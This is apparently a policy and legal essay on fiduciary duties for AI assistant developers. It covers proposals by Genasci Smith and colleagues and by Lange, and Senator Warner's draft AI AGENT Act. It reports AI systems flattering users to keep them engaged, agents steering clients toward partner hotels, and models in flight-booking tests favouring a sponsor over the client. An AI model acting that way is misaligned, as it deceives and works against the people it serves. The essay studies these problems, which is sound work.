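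Genasci Smith and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients or clients as well as to shareholders, and that the duty to the client sometimes prevails. But this does not help much if the company cannot make money without the conflict of interest. Khan and Pozen's argument therefore seems strongest against a free chatbot funded by advertising, and weaker against one that clients pay for and could stop using.

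### Duties for AI agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty, which would apply only when an AI agent acts for a client with authority she has given it. They would start with healthcare and finance. The developer and deployer would have at least four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** They would disclose referral fees, shared revenue and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions.
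- **No harmful steering.** They would ensure that the agent did not steer clients towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermined clients' interests.
- **Limits on data.** They would use what they learned from a client's use of the agent only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use.
- **Consent to serious actions.** They would get the client's approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

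One of their examples is an agent that books an expensive hotel for a client because the hotel is a partner of the company, without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews. They also discuss Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites for clients. Amazon does not tell clients how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects the agent's recommendations.

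The steering rule targets a stake in what the client chooses, such as a commission. It would not clearly cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter people so that they returned, because flattery does not steer them towards a partner's hotel. The limits on data would be more likely to apply. Genasci Smith and colleagues list model training among the uses that need consent, so a developer would have to ask a client before training on her reactions to the agent. But like Ash's users, she would be consenting to the use of her data, not to the resulting advice.

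Some proponents of a duty of loyalty do not expect private lawsuits to be enough. A client who pays $40 too much for a hotel may never find out, and would have little reason to sue if she did. They would also require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already has power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about their products, but it could try to use the same power against an AI agent that secretly favours the company that owns it.

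Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would put a simple version of the duty of loyalty into federal law. Providers of AI agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. Agents could not act in ways that benefit the provider but harm the user. A federal standards agency would also develop ways to verify who runs an agent and what the user has authorised it to do, but the draft does not require registered providers to adopt them. As of August 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft, and Genasci Smith and colleagues called its future in the Senate uncertain.

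Under Warner's draft, someone would have to show that the agent's conduct had harmed the user. For an expensive hotel, comparing two prices may be enough. Harm from advice about whether to have an operation or leave a job would be much harder to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Lange's duty on the developer

Lange proposes a duty that a developer can breach even if no client is worse off. He argues that developers give an undertaking by how they design their products. An assistant that expresses concern for a client and remembers her problems invites her to rely on it, and he thinks the developer should be held to that undertaking even if its terms of service disclaim any such duty.

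Lange names three things that strengthen the undertaking: what the system is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long it is designed to keep people using it. Companion chatbots are the clearest case, but he thinks a general-purpose assistant can also qualify if someone has used it for months, given it standing instructions, and told it a lot about her life.

A British court seems unlikely to agree. Johnson's documents also promised a loan that best met his "individual requirements", yet the Supreme Court found no undertaking of loyalty. The Supreme Court also told courts to examine the terms of any contract carefully, so a disclaimer would probably count for more than Lange suggests. Lange's best reply is that the car dealer was selling a car, while a person may use an AI assistant only for its advice. His argument is also mainly about what developers ought to do, and it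 could persuade a legislature even if it failed in court.

Lange adds two duties to loyalty and care. One is candour, which requires the developer to tell clients what they need to know to protect themselves, including when it makes an important change to the system. The assistant must also be candid in the conversation itself. Clients who are warned only at sign-up that it tends to agree with people will forget the warning or assume that the answer in front of them is an exception.

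Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change a system that people already rely on. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off if its assistant challenged them more, announces the change in advance, and goes ahead although it expects to lose some of them. Lange thinks this can still be a breach, because the users never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. This is the least convincing part of his account. It could make a developer hesitate to fix an assistant that flatters people, even though loyalty and candour both require the fix. Lange does allow changes that the law requires, and suggests letting users choose between settings where possible.

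Lange also interprets the duty of care as a duty to look for harm. People who become more isolated or deluded over months of conversations may not notice, but the developer could see the pattern across many users. Under this reading, a developer that could look for such harm and does not is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange admits that this means watching users more closely. The monitoring would also conflict with the limits on data that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, unless users consented to it or the law made an exception.

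### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange borrows a sequence of duties for handling conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if he can. If he cannot, he must neutralise it so that it does not affect his judgement. If he can do neither, he must stop the activity. A firm that receives $50 for selling fund B could eliminate the conflict by refusing the money, or try to neutralise it by having someone who knows nothing about the commission choose the fund. If neither were possible, it would have to stop advising on those funds.

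Lange suggests four ways for a developer to neutralise its interest in keeping people engaged:

- Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who train and test the assistant.
- Have independent reviewers check the training and testing against users' interests.
- Record the reasons for decisions that affect users.
- Make identifiable people responsible for those decisions.

But Lange doubts that these measures will be enough for current assistants. A firm can remove an advisor's commission and keep her expertise, whereas current methods cannot easily undo the influence of a metric used in training. He concludes that developers who train assistants on retention or revenue already have a conflict of interest, and must stop using those metrics if they cannot neutralise the conflict.

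### Can a developer separate engagement from advice?

Lange is right that a developer cannot simply delete a reward's influence from a trained model. But human advisors differ from models less in this respect than he suggests, because removing commissions would not have changed the minds of the Canadian advisors who believed in expensive funds.

Before training, engagement is easier to separate, because the developer chooses how much weight to give it. Suppose the reward for an answer is

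*u* + *λe*

where *u* measures the benefit to the client, *e* measures engagement, and *λ* is the weight on engagement. Both measures run from 0 to 10. The table shows the reward for three possible answers when *λ* is 0.1.

| Answer | Benefit (*u*) | Engagement (*e*) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Slightly flattering | 7.8 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Very flattering | 6.0 | 5 | 6.5 |

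Training would favour the slightly flattering answer over the honest one. The very flattering answer would beat the honest one only if *λ* were above two-thirds. In general, training favours an answer that is worse for the client only if the loss in *u* is smaller than *λ* times the gain in *e*. With *λ* at 0.1, it can never favour an answer more than 1 point worse for her.

A small weight therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove the conflict. Some clients might accept the remaining conflict in return for a free service, but fiduciary law is usually stricter. The developer's measure of benefit would also be imperfect in practice. Even the smaller weight on hearts in Meta's trial made its chatbot less helpful.

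Setting the weight to zero would remove engagement from the reward, but the developer would still want people to keep using its product, and that could influence which model it releases. Suppose it trains ten versions without rewarding engagement, tests them all on users, and launches the one that brings the most people back. If flattery brings people back, as Slingshot AI's simulations suggest it can, the developer has again selected for flattery.

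Lange's organisational measures would be most useful at this stage. The people who choose between versions do not need to see how many users each one brings back, and an outside reviewer could check that they had not seen those figures. The measures would do little for a model whose reward already included engagement, because training would still favour engagement whichever team was in charge.

### Rewards based on clients' results

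Lange's argument about engagement does not extend to every advisor trained on outcomes. Rewarding a model for how well clients do shapes its advice just as deeply, but Lange sees no conflict if the signal really tracks the client's benefit, because loyalty requires pursuing that benefit. The objection to engagement depends both on the developer's own interest in it and on the difficulty of separating it from the advice.

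The developer's interest can still affect the advice through the way it measures results. For example, a company might reward an AI pension advisor for clients' gains after one month because monthly gains look good in its advertisements. The model may then learn to recommend risky investments that happened to do well during training. By Lange's test for imperfect measures, that would be a failure of care. It would also be a breach of loyalty if the company knowingly kept the measure for its advertisements.

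If an AI company takes 20% of clients' gains and none of their losses, rewarding its model for the company's fee income would push the model to take the same risks as a human manager paid a one-sided performance fee. Rewarding the model for clients' gains and losses after fees would avoid this problem, even if the company kept charging the same fee.

Even a developer with nothing to gain may have to choose between clients. Suppose a change in the model's advice makes 99 clients better off by 1 point each and one client worse off by 50. The total reward rises by 49, so training favours the change. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. The UK Supreme Court notes that a trustee may have to benefit some people at the expense of others and can do so loyally if he is disinterested. By that standard, the developer would not be disloyal to the client who was made worse off merely because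 its training favoured the majority. That client would have a better complaint under the duty of care if the developer had never checked whether advice that helped clients on average seriously harmed some of them.

### What companies already promise

Some developers have already published commitments that resemble a duty of loyalty. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, says that the assistant should not flatter users or treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution says that Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people and should not encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve those people. Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the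 people it is talking to.

As written, these commitments go further than anything the car dealers offered their customers. But they mostly describe how the companies want their models to behave, and in the flight-booking tests, models from both companies sometimes put a sponsor ahead of the client. Lange's duty of loyalty applies to the developer's own decisions, including what it measures and rewards. Correcting a model's behaviour can improve its answers without removing the developer's incentive to skew them in the future.

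A published promise can have some legal force. The SEC's case against Schwab rested on the difference between what the firm told clients and how it set the cash levels, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims in other industries. But promises are easiest to enforce when they are specific. A regulator could check a statement such as "we do not reward our models for return visits" against training records, but would struggle to prove that a company did not sincerely want its model to be honest. A company that relies on promises alone therefore has a reason to keep them vague, and it can usually rewrite them when its business changes.

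A company under a legal duty could not avoid liability by promising less. Depending on how the legislature wrote it, the duty could also give regulators access to the training records and give clients a remedy. Under English law, a fiduciary who secretly takes a commission must give up the money even if the client has lost nothing. Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's gives clients a comparable right.
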